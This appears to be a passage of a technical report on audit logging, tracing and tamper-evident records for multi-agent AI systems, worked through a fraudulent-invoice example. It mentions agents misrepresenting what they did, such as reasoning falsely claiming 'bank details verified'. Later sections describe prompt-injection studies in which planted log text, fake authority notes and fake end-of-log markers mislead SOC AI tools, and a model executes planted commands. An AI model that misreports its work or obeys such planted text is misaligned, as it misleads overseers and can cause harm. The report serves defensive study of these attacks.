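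The version field needs more than a release number, because someone can rewrite an agent's instructions without touching its code, and the missing account comparison would be in the check agent's instructions. OpenTelemetry makes the instructions an opt-in field, but a company could log a digest of them, which would at least show when they changed. The name of the requested model can also be misleading. OpenTelemetry warns that services with the same interface may pass requests to other providers' models, so the model named in the response is worth logging too.

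Existing formats are least helpful for recording delegation. A token typically shows what its holder may do, but not every person and agent through which the authority passed. Fisher and Galluzzo point to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry the authorization context along a chain of calls and help ensure that each delegation narrows the authority. Until something like it is common, the orchestrator has to log each grant itself. If a person approved the payment, the record should include what that person saw. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking, and a record of the click alone doesn't show whether the person considered the request.

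Sharif requires every record of a policy decision to show whether it was written before or after the action. Sharif also requires a denial to be recorded before execution, since a denial recorded only afterwards doesn't prove that anything stopped the action.

Sharif defines "success" as an action that "completed as intended", and this definition would include the false payment. It is safer to store the technical status and the agent's answer separately, and to let someone correct the assessment later without overwriting the original.

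### How a trace ID travels, and where it gets lost

Several of these fields are of little use until the SOC can join the records. In a direct call between agents, this normally works as follows.

1. When the orchestrator starts a task, its tracing library creates a trace ID and opens a first span. The trace ID in the invoice example is 8f3c, although real ones are much longer.
2. Before the orchestrator calls the retrieval agent, the library opens a span for the call. It writes the trace ID and the new span's ID into a header of the request. The web standard for this, W3C Trace Context, names the header "traceparent".
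3. The library on the retrieval agent's side reads the header. It opens its own span under the same trace ID and stores the orchestrator's span ID as the parent.
4. If the retrieval agent calls a tool or another agent, its library sends the same trace ID onward, with the ID of the retrieval agent's current span.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a collector. The tracing system groups them by trace ID and uses the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree.

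The model plays no part in this, and it shouldn't. If a developer has the model repeat the trace ID in its messages, it may drop a digit, or hidden text in a document may cause it to use a different ID.

If the orchestrator passes approved invoices to the payment agent through a queue, no direct request carries the header, so the orchestrator has to copy the IDs into the queued message's attributes and the payment agent has to read them from there. Even then, the receiver frequently starts a new trace, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions*. AWS, which sells queues and tracing tools, therefore recommends adding a correlation ID, which the application creates once and passes on unchanged, whatever the tracing system does. If the company created one for each incoming invoice, searching for it would find both the trace that ends at the queue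 and the trace that begins there.

If the payment agent pays fifty invoices in one batch, the batch has fifty causes, but a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to other spans, so the payment agent can add a link for each invoice. The agent also needs to record each payment separately, or all fifty correlation IDs will lead to the same entry.

Common mistakes listed by AWS include agents creating a new trace ID at each boundary instead of passing on the one they received, and developers tracing direct calls but forgetting the queues. Tool calls also often go untraced. In the invoice case, if the supplier lookup had no span, the trace would show a two-second pause in the check agent's work but not what the agent had consulted. TrueFoundry notes that OpenTelemetry's draft conventions for MCP cover passing trace context, but both the agent and the tool server have to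 support it.

When agents share data through something like the supplier register, no request header passes from one agent to the next. An agent that changes an entry should store its own trace ID with the entry, and an agent that reads the entry should log which version it read. The two tasks keep separate traces, but the SOC can then get from one trace to the other.

Sharif's draft also has a parent field, but it refers to the previous record in the same session, whatever caused the new one. If the orchestrator calls two agents at once, OpenTelemetry gives both calls the same parent, while Sharif's format makes the first call recorded the parent of the second. This sequence helps show that no record is missing, but an investigator who reads it as cause and effect may blame the wrong agent. A log needs both kinds of link, in fields with different names.

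### The false invoice in four records

With these fields, the SOC can work backwards from the payment. The four records below are invented and use the same payment as before. All have trace ID 8f3c, and the program that answered each call wrote the record. The orchestrator acted under the finance manager's standing policy for supplier invoices, which lets it order payments of up to EUR 25,000.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
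|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:13:02 | 09:13:31 | 09:13:33 | 09:14:07 |
| Span (parent) | 02 (01) | 03 (01) | 04 (03) | 05 (01) |
| Caller | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Check agent | Orchestrator |
| Callee | Retrieval agent | Check agent | Supplier register | Payment agent |
| Received | "Extract invoice 4471" | Supplier name, EUR 18,400, account ending 7731 | Supplier name, EUR 18,400 | "Pay invoice 4471", EUR 18,400, account ending 7731 |
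| Returned | Supplier name, EUR 18,400, account ending 7731 | "Approved" | Supplier exists, open order for EUR 18,400 | "Payment sent" |
| Data touched | Invoice file, with digest | Supplier register | Supplier entry, version 6 | Bank connection |
| Policy decision | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow: below EUR 25,000 |
| Outcome | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed |

The real supplier has complained, so the investigator knows the account should end in 2209. Record 4 shows that the payment agent received the wrong number. The record's parent is span 01, which belongs to the orchestrator, so the investigator next looks at what else the orchestrator did in that span.

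Record 2 shows that the number was already wrong when it reached the check agent. Record 3 contains nothing false, because the register correctly confirmed the supplier and the order, and the check agent never queried it about the account. In record 1, the false number is in the reply but not in the request, so it must have come from the invoice file or from the retrieval agent's reading of that file.

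The investigator now opens the invoice file and uses the digest to confirm that it is the one the agent read. Suppose the visible page gives the account ending in 2209, but also contains an instruction to use 7731, hidden in white text on a white background. Then the retrieval agent's reply in record 1 is the first false statement by any agent, and the hidden text explains it. If the file contained only 2209, the agent misread it. If the page openly gave 7731, the agent accurately reported a fraudulent invoice, and the first false statement was the fraudster's.

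The records can also show that a number changed on its way to the check agent. Record 1 would then show 2209 in the reply, and record 2 would show 7731 arriving at the check agent. Either someone altered a message in transit or the orchestrator changed the number. To tell which, the SOC would need the orchestrator's own copies of the reply it received and the request it sent.

### Where the documents disagree or are silent

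This investigation would fail if the logs held only digests. Records 1, 2 and 4 all contain the false account number, but the rest of each message differs, so their digests would differ too and investigators couldn't use them to trace the number. Digests can be used to check that sender and receiver have the same message, or that a file hasn't changed.

Sharif nevertheless recommends logging hashes, a type of digest, instead of raw inputs and outputs, to keep personal data out of the log. But the six agencies want logs to record what information an agent retrieved and to capture tool results in human-readable form. OpenTelemetry leaves the choice to the company. Both concerns are legitimate, and a log with every supplier's bank details is itself worth stealing. A sensible compromise is to keep digests in the log that the whole SOC searches and the content in a separate store that only investigators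 can open. For the few most important fields, such as the account number, the log could also keep the last four digits.

The documents differ even more on the model's reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The six agencies list internal reasoning among the things to monitor, and OWASP's sample record has a field for it. The required and recommended fields in OpenTelemetry's agent-call span don't include it, and AU-3 doesn't mention it. Sharif's format has an optional hash that covers reasoning. The hash could later prove that a stored copy of the text is genuine, but the text can't be recovered from it.

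A company that records an agent's reasoning should treat it as the agent's account of what it did, which may be wrong. The six agencies warn that agents can misrepresent their actions, and they recommend looking for discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviour. In the invoice case, the check agent's reasoning might include "bank details verified" although record 3 shows that it never asked about the account. That sentence would help the SOC see what the agent wrongly believed or claimed, but it couldn't replace record 3. The agencies also note that long reasoning chains make logs very large and hard to search, so it seems reasonable to prioritise keeping the reasoning behind payments and other costly actions.

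The documents offer very little guidance on calls to another organisation's agents, and none of it gives the SOC a right to see what happened on that organisation's side. The six agencies warn about malicious or compromised third-party agents and recommend a registry of trusted components, but their logging advice doesn't distinguish a company's own agents from anyone else's. OpenTelemetry's span for remote agents covers the caller's side. The component inventory proposed for ACS would list each outside A2A agent's address and protocol version, with an optional reference to its Agent Card.

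If the supplier-check agent belonged to an outside firm, record 2 would have to come from the orchestrator's side, and record 3 would be in the firm's systems, if it existed at all. The company could still save the full request and reply, the A2A task ID and the Agent Card as it stood that day. It could also send its trace ID, though the firm's software might ignore it. The company would need a contract to get anything more, one that obliges the firm to keep its own trace and hand it over for a particular task on request. Without that contract, the company could prove that it sent the account number and received "Approved", but could not tell whether the firm's agent had looked at the number.

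## Keeping the record complete, trustworthy and affordable

A company that records all ten fields for its own agents can still lose the evidence. The tracing system may discard most records to save space, someone may alter the rest, or the retention period may end before the supplier complains.

### How sampling breaks a chain

Tracing systems often keep only a sample of the data that programs produce, because storing all of it is expensive. *Gleaner* (2026), a study of sampling for microservices, reports that modern systems can produce terabytes of traces a day.

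Suppose an invoice task has six steps, each in a different program, and each program independently keeps 10% of its spans. The chance that all six spans survive is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so a company with 1,000 invoices a day would get a complete chain about once in 1,000 days. If the orchestrator instead decides once, at the start of the task, whether to keep the spans, and every other program follows that decision, one chain in ten survives, or about 100 a day. Both methods store the same number of spans on average. Real tasks are often longer, and *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gives a typical range of tens to a few hundred spans, so independent sampling would almost never preserve a whole task.

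OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes calculating the single sampling decision from the trace ID, so that programs with the same ID and sampling rate reach the same decision. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that each program follow its caller and drop its own spans when the caller has marked the request as unsampled. That is fine for finding slow services, but a compromised orchestrator could mark its payment requests as unsampled, and the payment agent would discard the evidence. The payment agent should record every payment, even if the request is marked as unsampled.

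Deciding once per trace whether to keep it also helps only if the task has a single trace. According to *ClawTrace* (2026), general tracing tools treat each sub-agent as a separate trace, and a queue often starts a new one too. If an invoice task is split into three traces with separate decisions, only one chain in a thousand is kept whole. Calculating the decision from the correlation ID would avoid this.

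Even when sampling keeps chains whole, a 10% rate discards the record of any given false payment nine times out of ten. If a fraudster changed the account on twenty invoices, the SOC would have an 88% chance of keeping at least one chain and learning how the fraud worked, but on average it would have traces for only two of the twenty payments. For averages, a sample of 1% or less can often represent the rest very accurately, as OpenTelemetry points out, but it would probably miss any particular payment.

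The alternative is tail sampling, which means deciding which traces to keep after the task has finished. The system can then keep every trace with an error or a long delay. It has to hold all the spans until the task ends, which can take dozens or hundreds of machines, and under heavy load it may switch to a simpler method. The false payment had no error or delay, so it would count as routine under the usual rules. A better rule would keep any trace that contains a payment or a change to the supplier register. It could also keep any trace in which the account differs from the last one used, but a company that can write that rule should use it to stop the payment.

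For costly actions, it is simpler to keep every trace. AWS recommends capturing all traces of security-critical operations and sampling only high-volume routine ones. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* goes further and advises against sampling agent calls at all. Many companies can afford this. OpenTelemetry suggests that sampling may not be worth it at tens of small traces per second or fewer, and 1,000 invoices a day is only about one every 86 seconds.

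### A chain of three entries

Someone could also change or delete the stored records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In practice, the agent sends its records to a separate collector, which can add entries to the store but can't change old ones. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also keeps the signing key outside the tools the agent can call.

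Someone still administers that store, so changes to the log should also be detectable. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) writes this as h<sub>i</sub> = H(r<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i−1</sub>), where r<sub>i</sub> is the record, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two.

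Real hash functions are too complex to work by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. The rule adds the previous hash to the number in the new entry, multiplies the sum by 13 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry contains 7731 and uses 0 as the previous hash, so 13 × (0 + 7731) = 100,503 and its hash is 503. The second entry contains 4471, so 13 × (503 + 4471) = 64,662 and its hash is 662.

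| Entry | Hash when written | Hash if someone changes 7731 to 2209 and recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieval agent returned account 7731 | 503 | 717 |
| 2. Check agent approved invoice 4471 | 662 | 444 |
| 3. Payment agent sent EUR 18400 | 806 | 972 |

Suppose someone wants to hide that the false number came from the retrieval agent, so they change entry 1 to the supplier's real account. Anyone who recalculates the first hash will get 717, but the log will still contain 503. If the person changes that hash to 717 too, the hash in entry 2 will be wrong, because 662 depends on 503. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all three hashes and leave a consistent chain that ends in 972. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without it.

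A checkpoint protects against both. At regular intervals, the system signs the latest hash and the number of entries and sends them somewhere the log's administrators can't alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests locked storage or a public transparency log. If the outside copy records the hash 806 after three entries, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that an append-only log run within the operator's own systems does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator. With hourly checkpoints, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries.

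Hash chains tend to perform well in tests. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain with a secret key exposed all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. This is mathematically expected when the attacker doesn't have the key, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. Chaining also takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core. This was 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list, but about 500 times the average rate in ATARC's projection for 1,000 agents.

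### What a valid chain leaves open

If nobody alters the three entries, the chain will verify even though the account number in the first is false. A hash chain can prove that an entry hasn't changed since a checkpoint, but not that the entry was true when the agent wrote it or that the agent recorded everything it did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

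Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on the harness, the program that runs an agent's model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness keep false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

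Harnesses can lose records without any sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, and it left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers also had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and it found none that kept records an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed.

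Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies as altered, along with 10% of the clean ones. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones.

### Comparing independent records

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record, kept by a separate process that logged all traffic between the harness and its model, every program started and every file changed. They compared this log with the harness's own record, treating anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a rewrite. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. On an earlier set, it found 109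 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added more exemptions for harmless differences.

These were single coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the success rates may not carry over to agents that call each other. The method should still transfer, because both agents in a call can record it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records one span when an agent sends a message and another when the other agent receives it. The third record can come from a gateway, a flow record or the bank.

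Such comparisons are still uncommon. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found only a few logging systems that combine records from inside the agent with records from the boundary.

| Mismatch | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The caller recorded a call, but the callee and the network did not | The call failed before it left, or the caller invented it |
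| The caller and the network recorded it, but the callee did not | The callee's logging failed, the callee is hiding the call, or another program answered |
| The callee recorded it, but the caller did not | The caller left it out, or someone else used the caller's credential |
| Both agents recorded it, with different content | Someone altered the message on the way, or one record is false |
| The bank recorded a payment, but no agent did | An agent bypassed its logging, or a person or another program used its account |
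| The agent recorded an approval, but the authorization server did not | The agent's own interface logged a click that never became a valid permission |
| All the records agree | The call probably happened as recorded, but its content may still be false |

Ordinary faults can cause most of these mismatches. Clocks drift, networks retry, and A2A may deliver a completion notice twice. Sampling makes mismatches especially hard to interpret, because a missing span is almost no evidence of a problem if the check agent keeps only 10% of its spans.

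Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a sound rule for gaps in logs. In a hypothetical example, a company requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before an agent sends it. For one email, the approval log is complete but contains no approval, so Zhao counts the email as a violation. For another, the company lost that hour of the log in a storage migration, so Zhao leaves the question undecided. A SOC that adopts this rule must also monitor its logging to know which hours are complete.

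### What it costs to keep

The six agencies warn that agents' logs are large and often repetitive, and the few measurements available support them. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that tracing added only 0.1% to the time a request took, but the trace averaged 4.6 MB per request and the largest reached 27.46 MB. At the average size, 1,000 invoices a day would produce 4.6 GB of traces daily, or about 1.7 TB a year. Keeping a second record to check the first takes more space. The one Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it.

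A few tasks take up most of the disk space, so averages can mislead. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured everything that agents left on disk, including logs and saved states. In one company's system for supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB, but one task in ten left 81 MB or more. The total was about 56 GB after roughly 1,000 rounds of work.

Much of this is duplication, since some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step. In one test by Yu and colleagues, an agent read the same 2 KB file 200 times and produced 323 MB of saved data. Storing each repeated piece once and pointing to it afterwards cut the space by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and the researchers could still reconstruct the conversations as well as before. A company should try this before it starts sampling, because it saves space without losing evidence.

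How long to keep the records depends on how late a problem can surface. The supplier in the invoice case complained after some weeks, so a 14-day retention period would have erased the trace before the complaint arrived. The law may also require logging. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic event logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but doesn't specify which records would settle a given question. Whether an invoice agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does.

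### Personal data and secrets

Prompts and tool results can contain names, bank details, passwords and access keys. Investigators never need a working password, so the collector should remove passwords and keys before it stores or hashes a record. Account numbers are harder to handle because the SOC needs them as evidence.

Storing hashes in place of content works for some purposes. *SMetric* (2026) describes two sets of production traces from a commercial coding agent that store request content only as hashes, in line with the provider's privacy policy. The researchers could still measure how often content repeated. But a plain hash of an account number offers little protection, because an attacker can hash every plausible number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and it still lets the SOC see whether two records contain the same account number.

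Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so old personal data has to be deleted another way. *aiAuthZ* calculates each entry's hash from a digest of the content and stores the content separately, in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content but keeps the entry, so the chain still verifies, and it records the erasure in a new entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts content by default and can disclose one event at a time, so an auditor could read the entry for invoice 4471 without seeing other suppliers' details.

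### Instructions inside the log

Many SOCs now use AI tools to read their logs, so attackers can target those tools with text that ends up in the logs. In the version of the invoice case with hidden white text, a complete trace would contain the text that misled the retrieval agent. The fraudster could add a sentence to that text aimed at the SOC's model, such as a claim that the finance department had already approved the new account.

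In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well this works by putting instructions into synthetic logs of attacks and giving the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. With no defences, a false claim of authority, such as a note from a "SOC admin" that the entry was on an approved list, succeeded in 68% of cases. Summaries were more vulnerable. A fake end-of-log marker, followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless, led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases.

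Defences helped unevenly. Marking each field as untrusted data cut the success rate of the false-authority attack on classification from 68% to 15%. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers gave the lowest average success rate across all attacks and tasks, 11.8% compared with 26.6% for no defence, but the same false-authority attack still succeeded 33% of the time. A SOC should therefore test its own tool on its own tasks. Newer models may resist these tricks better, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how they would perform.

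The danger is greater when the tool can also act. *LogJack* (2026) tested debugging agents on cloud logs containing planted commands. Llama 3.3 70B, another 2024 model, carried out the commands word for word in 86.2% of trials where it could act. In some cases it downloaded and ran a program from the internet. Filters from three large cloud providers and an open-source classifier checked the model's input but missed the commands, because the log format disguised them.

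Tamper-evident storage does not protect against planted text, because it preserves the text exactly as it arrived. An AI tool that reads agents' messages should have no power to close alerts, release payments or change systems. Pandey and Bhujang also suggest requiring the tool to cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". An analyst can then see at once if the only support for the new bank account is a sentence from the invoice itself.

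## Experiments on how failures spread between agents

Even a complete and trustworthy record shows a cascading failure only after it has spread. Researchers have studied how failures spread and what stops them by planting errors in small teams of agents and counting how many agents adopted the errors.

An honest error spreads when other agents accept it, as the check agent accepted the false account number. A planted instruction spreads when an agent obeys it and passes it on. Load spreads when an agent gets no usable answer and tries again or makes a new plan, because every attempt causes more calls further along the chain. If three agents in that chain each try three times before giving up, one request can turn into 27 calls to the last system.

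In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario that combines all three. A small orchestration flaw makes planning, retrieval and execution agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vaguely defined tasks, until the extra calls strain the system. Some steps then fail, agents fill the gaps with invented results, and the next agents accept these as true. Under these conditions, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which returns harmful instructions, compromises a second agent and exposes sensitive data.

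The scenario is hypothetical and does not show how often such a chain of events would occur, but the order of events is useful. The load comes first and shows up in call counts that a SOC can easily collect. The invented results and harmful instructions arrive later, in messages that may look normal. A team that treats a surge of replanning purely as a performance problem could miss what follows.

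Researchers have mostly studied how errors and instructions spread between agents. Load deserves more attention, since *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

### When an error grows

A rough model, similar to those used for epidemics, shows when an error will grow:

R = k × p × (1 − c)

Here k is the number of agents that receive an output, p is the chance that each adopts the error, and c is the chance that something catches the error before it spreads further. R is then the average number of agents that each misled agent misleads. The error tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1.

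Suppose the retrieval agent's output goes to three agents, and each has an even chance of using the false account number. If checks catch one error in five, R = 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the error grows. If checks catch two in five, R = 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and it declines.

At R = 0.9, an error declines but still reaches ten agents on average, including the first, before it disappears. The formula also shows that widely read sources need much better checks. With three readers and p = 0.5, c has to exceed one third to stop the growth. If twelve agents read the supplier register, c has to exceed 83%.

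The model omits loops, shared memory and correlated models, and each omission can make its predictions too optimistic. In a loop, an agent that rejected the false number may receive it again and accept it the second time. In shared memory, the false number stays available to every later reader, so k keeps rising until someone deletes the entry.

Correlation matters because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Three such agents may all accept the number or all reject it, which leaves the average unchanged but makes the worst case more common. A checker on the same model may also miss the same errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) separates these cases experimentally by giving the same error either to every agent that receives a shared input or to a single agent.

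### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a fuller model that allows for loops. For each agent i, they track s<sub>i</sub>(t), the chance that it holds the error at round t:

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) f<sub>i</sub>(t)

f<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − β s<sub>j</sub>(t))

δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and β is the chance that one colleague's output passes it on. The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. If two colleagues both hold the false account number and β is 0.37, the chance that agent i picks it up in that round is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

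From this they derive a condition for early growth, β × ρ(A) > δ. A is a table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections amplify a failure that keeps circulating. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read each other, 2 for a hub with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, because nothing returns to an earlier agent.

To estimate β and δ, they gave a meaningless codeword to one of five agents and counted how many repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The fitted curves match the data closely, but each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four data points. The low values of δ (at most 0.025) are weak evidence of how well agents correct errors, because agents have no reason to reject a codeword. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of their simulated attacks, it was typically off by about 17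 percentage points.

The growth condition also fails for one-way chains. It predicts no growth because ρ(A) is 0, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain as each agent passed it to the next. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor, and a SOC shouldn't use it to declare a pipeline safe.

Xie and colleagues ran their main tests on six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In the first test, they put an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the agent that receives the team's incoming work, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In another, they inserted a single false message into teams of four agents across 60 tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, running each task three times. The last column below shows results for messages that presented the false claim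 as compliance with a policy or an instruction.

| Framework | Arrangement | Agents in first test | Agents that adopted the notice | Runs corrupted by the false message, by type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% | 85.0–96.7% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| LangGraph | Hub and workers | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| CrewAI | Hub and workers | 4 | 100% | 31.7–51.7% |
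| AutoGen | All read all | 3 | 100% | 95.0–100% |
| CAMEL | All read all | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The notice got past the teams' reviewers. But these figures don't measure how honest errors spread. In the first test, the entry agent had the notice in its own instructions, so it was following them. When the researchers inserted a false claim as a message without any appeal to authority, it rarely corrupted the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the claim corrupted the result in 46.7% of runs.

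The false account number probably falls between these cases. It comes with no claim of authority, but from the agent whose job is to supply account numbers, and the orchestrator has no other source for it.

In the two hub arrangements, errors planted in the hub infected every agent. Errors planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, since they could spread only if the hub adopted them. This difference is a good reason to monitor orchestrators first. The low worker rates may not apply to the retrieval agent, though it is also a worker, because the invoice orchestrator routinely forwards the account number.

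There is less evidence on recovery. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. These figures give a rough idea of how much work someone would have to redo, but they don't measure how often a late correction fails. The values of δ fitted to the simulated attacks were between 0 and 0.02 per round, so agents rarely abandoned the error on their own. The paper also doesn't name the model that ran the agents, so it is hard to tell whether a newer one would resist better.

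### Tracing claims and sending them back

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that sits between the agents and records where each claim came from. GPT-4o mini splits every message into single claims, and a small language model compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. If a claim is contradicted, the defence returns it to the agent that sent it, along with the evidence. If a claim is neither confirmed nor contradicted, the defence either forwards it with a warning label or checks it fully, depending on the mode. In the balanced mode, it fully checks such claims only when they come from influential agents such as the hub.

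The researchers tested it on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. For comparison, they also had agents review their own messages before sending them.

| Method | Runs without the error in the result | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
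| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and providers usually charge by them.)

On LangGraph, the fast mode fell below these averages when the false claim was framed as compliance, keeping the error out of only 58.3% of runs. The full check relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, and a company would need an equivalent source of trusted facts, such as its suppliers' past account numbers.

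The most useful result for a SOC comes from a version of the defence that examined claims but could not block them or send them back. It kept the error out of 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and used more than four times as many tokens. An alert that reaches an analyst after the agents have finished would probably contain the error no better, though it could still help with the clean-up.

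### Failures that nobody planted

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures that occurred without sabotage. They collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, running on models such as GPT-4o. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system and its tasks. The researchers read 150 traces closely and identified 14 types of failure, with strong agreement between the human annotators (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

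They grouped the types of failure into system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Design failures include ignoring the task specification and repeating steps. Misalignment failures include proceeding without asking for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures include stopping too early and checking the result incorrectly. The invoice case would fit best under incorrect verification.

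Counting failure types doesn't show how one failure leads to another or which ones do harm. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues labelled. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents and, with Gemini 3 Flash, found repetition in more than half of both the successful and the failed runs. A SOC that alerts on every repeated step would therefore interrupt a lot of work that was going well. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

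The categories also fit some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of their failure types, including the loss of conversation history, depend on a shared process. If the supplier-check agent belonged to another company and kept its own records, new problems could appear, such as an orchestrator never discovering that the agent can do something the orchestrator needs.

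In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked errors over the course of debates between agents. Teams of typically three, five or seven agents debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, usually for up to five rounds. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, from LLaMA 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

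Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. The group recovered from a wrong initial majority about one time in three and abandoned a right one about one time in ten. A minority that started with the right answer was suppressed in 13.5% of debates and changed the group's answer in 5.8%.

In a comparison set of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but failures to recover appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. The size of that gap is uncertain because the AI model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the prompt used to label the successful debates hid the outcome. Pitre and colleagues sensibly interpret only the large differences.

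Going from three agents to seven did not significantly change the failure rate, but giving the agents documents to search cut it from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. A company worried about false account numbers should therefore give its check agent access to past payments before it adds a second check agent, because two agents that see only the invoice can agree on a false number.

### A second route for the evidence

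*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how the connections between agents affect the damage a faulty message does. The researchers delayed, dropped, shortened or altered messages in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B.

In the sequential arrangement, work passed from a planner to a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker. The hierarchical arrangement put a supervisor in charge of the worker. A third arrangement, called flat, kept the sequential path but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. With faults present, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential and 3.2% for the hierarchical.

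The size of the difference depends heavily on the test's design. The researchers damaged the evidence on one path, and only the flat arrangement had a clean copy on another. Its advantage almost disappeared when they dropped messages at earlier stages, before the worker had any evidence to send. A second path would help the invoice team if someone altered the account number between the retrieval agent and the check agent, but not if the retrieval agent had misread the invoice, since both paths would then carry the same wrong number.

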